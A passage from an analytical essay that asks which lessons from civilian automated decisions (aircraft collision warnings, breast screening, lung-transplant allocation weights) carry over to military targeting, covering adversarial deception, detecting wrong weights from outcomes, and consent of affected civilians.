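An army could copy the priority rule almost directly for its own vehicles and aircraft. Everyone would know in advance whether to follow headquarters or the onboard system when the two disagree, and headquarters would see what the system had ordered. Giving the machine priority is harder to copy. It works in a situation like Überlingen because both crews want to avoid a collision and their equipment cooperates. An enemy who knew that a crew always obeys its warning system could send a false signal to make the crew turn.

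Deception also weakens the lesson from breast screening. Tumours don't adapt to screening software, but an enemy who learned that a low risk score means only one reviewer would try to make his targets score low. Hospitals sometimes respond strategically to lung allocation rules too, but they still want patients to live.

Armies at war also have fewer chances to discover a wrong weight. If transplants for type O patients had risen in line with the total, there would have been about 357 instead of 276, a gap too large to be luck. With a tenth as many cases, there would have been 36 instead of 28, a gap that could easily be chance. An army may carry out thousands of strikes, but strikes differ from one another more than lung transplants do, and nobody reliably records every death, let alone what would have happened otherwise. By the time the army has enough cases, the enemy may have changed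 its methods.

Some of the network's practices would still help. A headquarters could publish its exchange rates internally, count harm separately for each kind of place or group, and give every emergency change of settings an expiry date. The port's forgotten cost ratio would then have expired on its own, although someone would have had to choose a safe setting for it to revert to.

Consent is the hardest thing to transfer to military decisions. People who write advance directives choose for themselves, and lung patients can object to the weights in a consultation, even if the board overrules them. People who live beside a military target can't help decide how much their lives count against an hour's delay, and an army would not show them the figures. Specialists in civilian harm could argue for them when a staff sets the weights, but the specialists would need the authority to block a choice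 of weights, and would still be guessing at what those people would accept.
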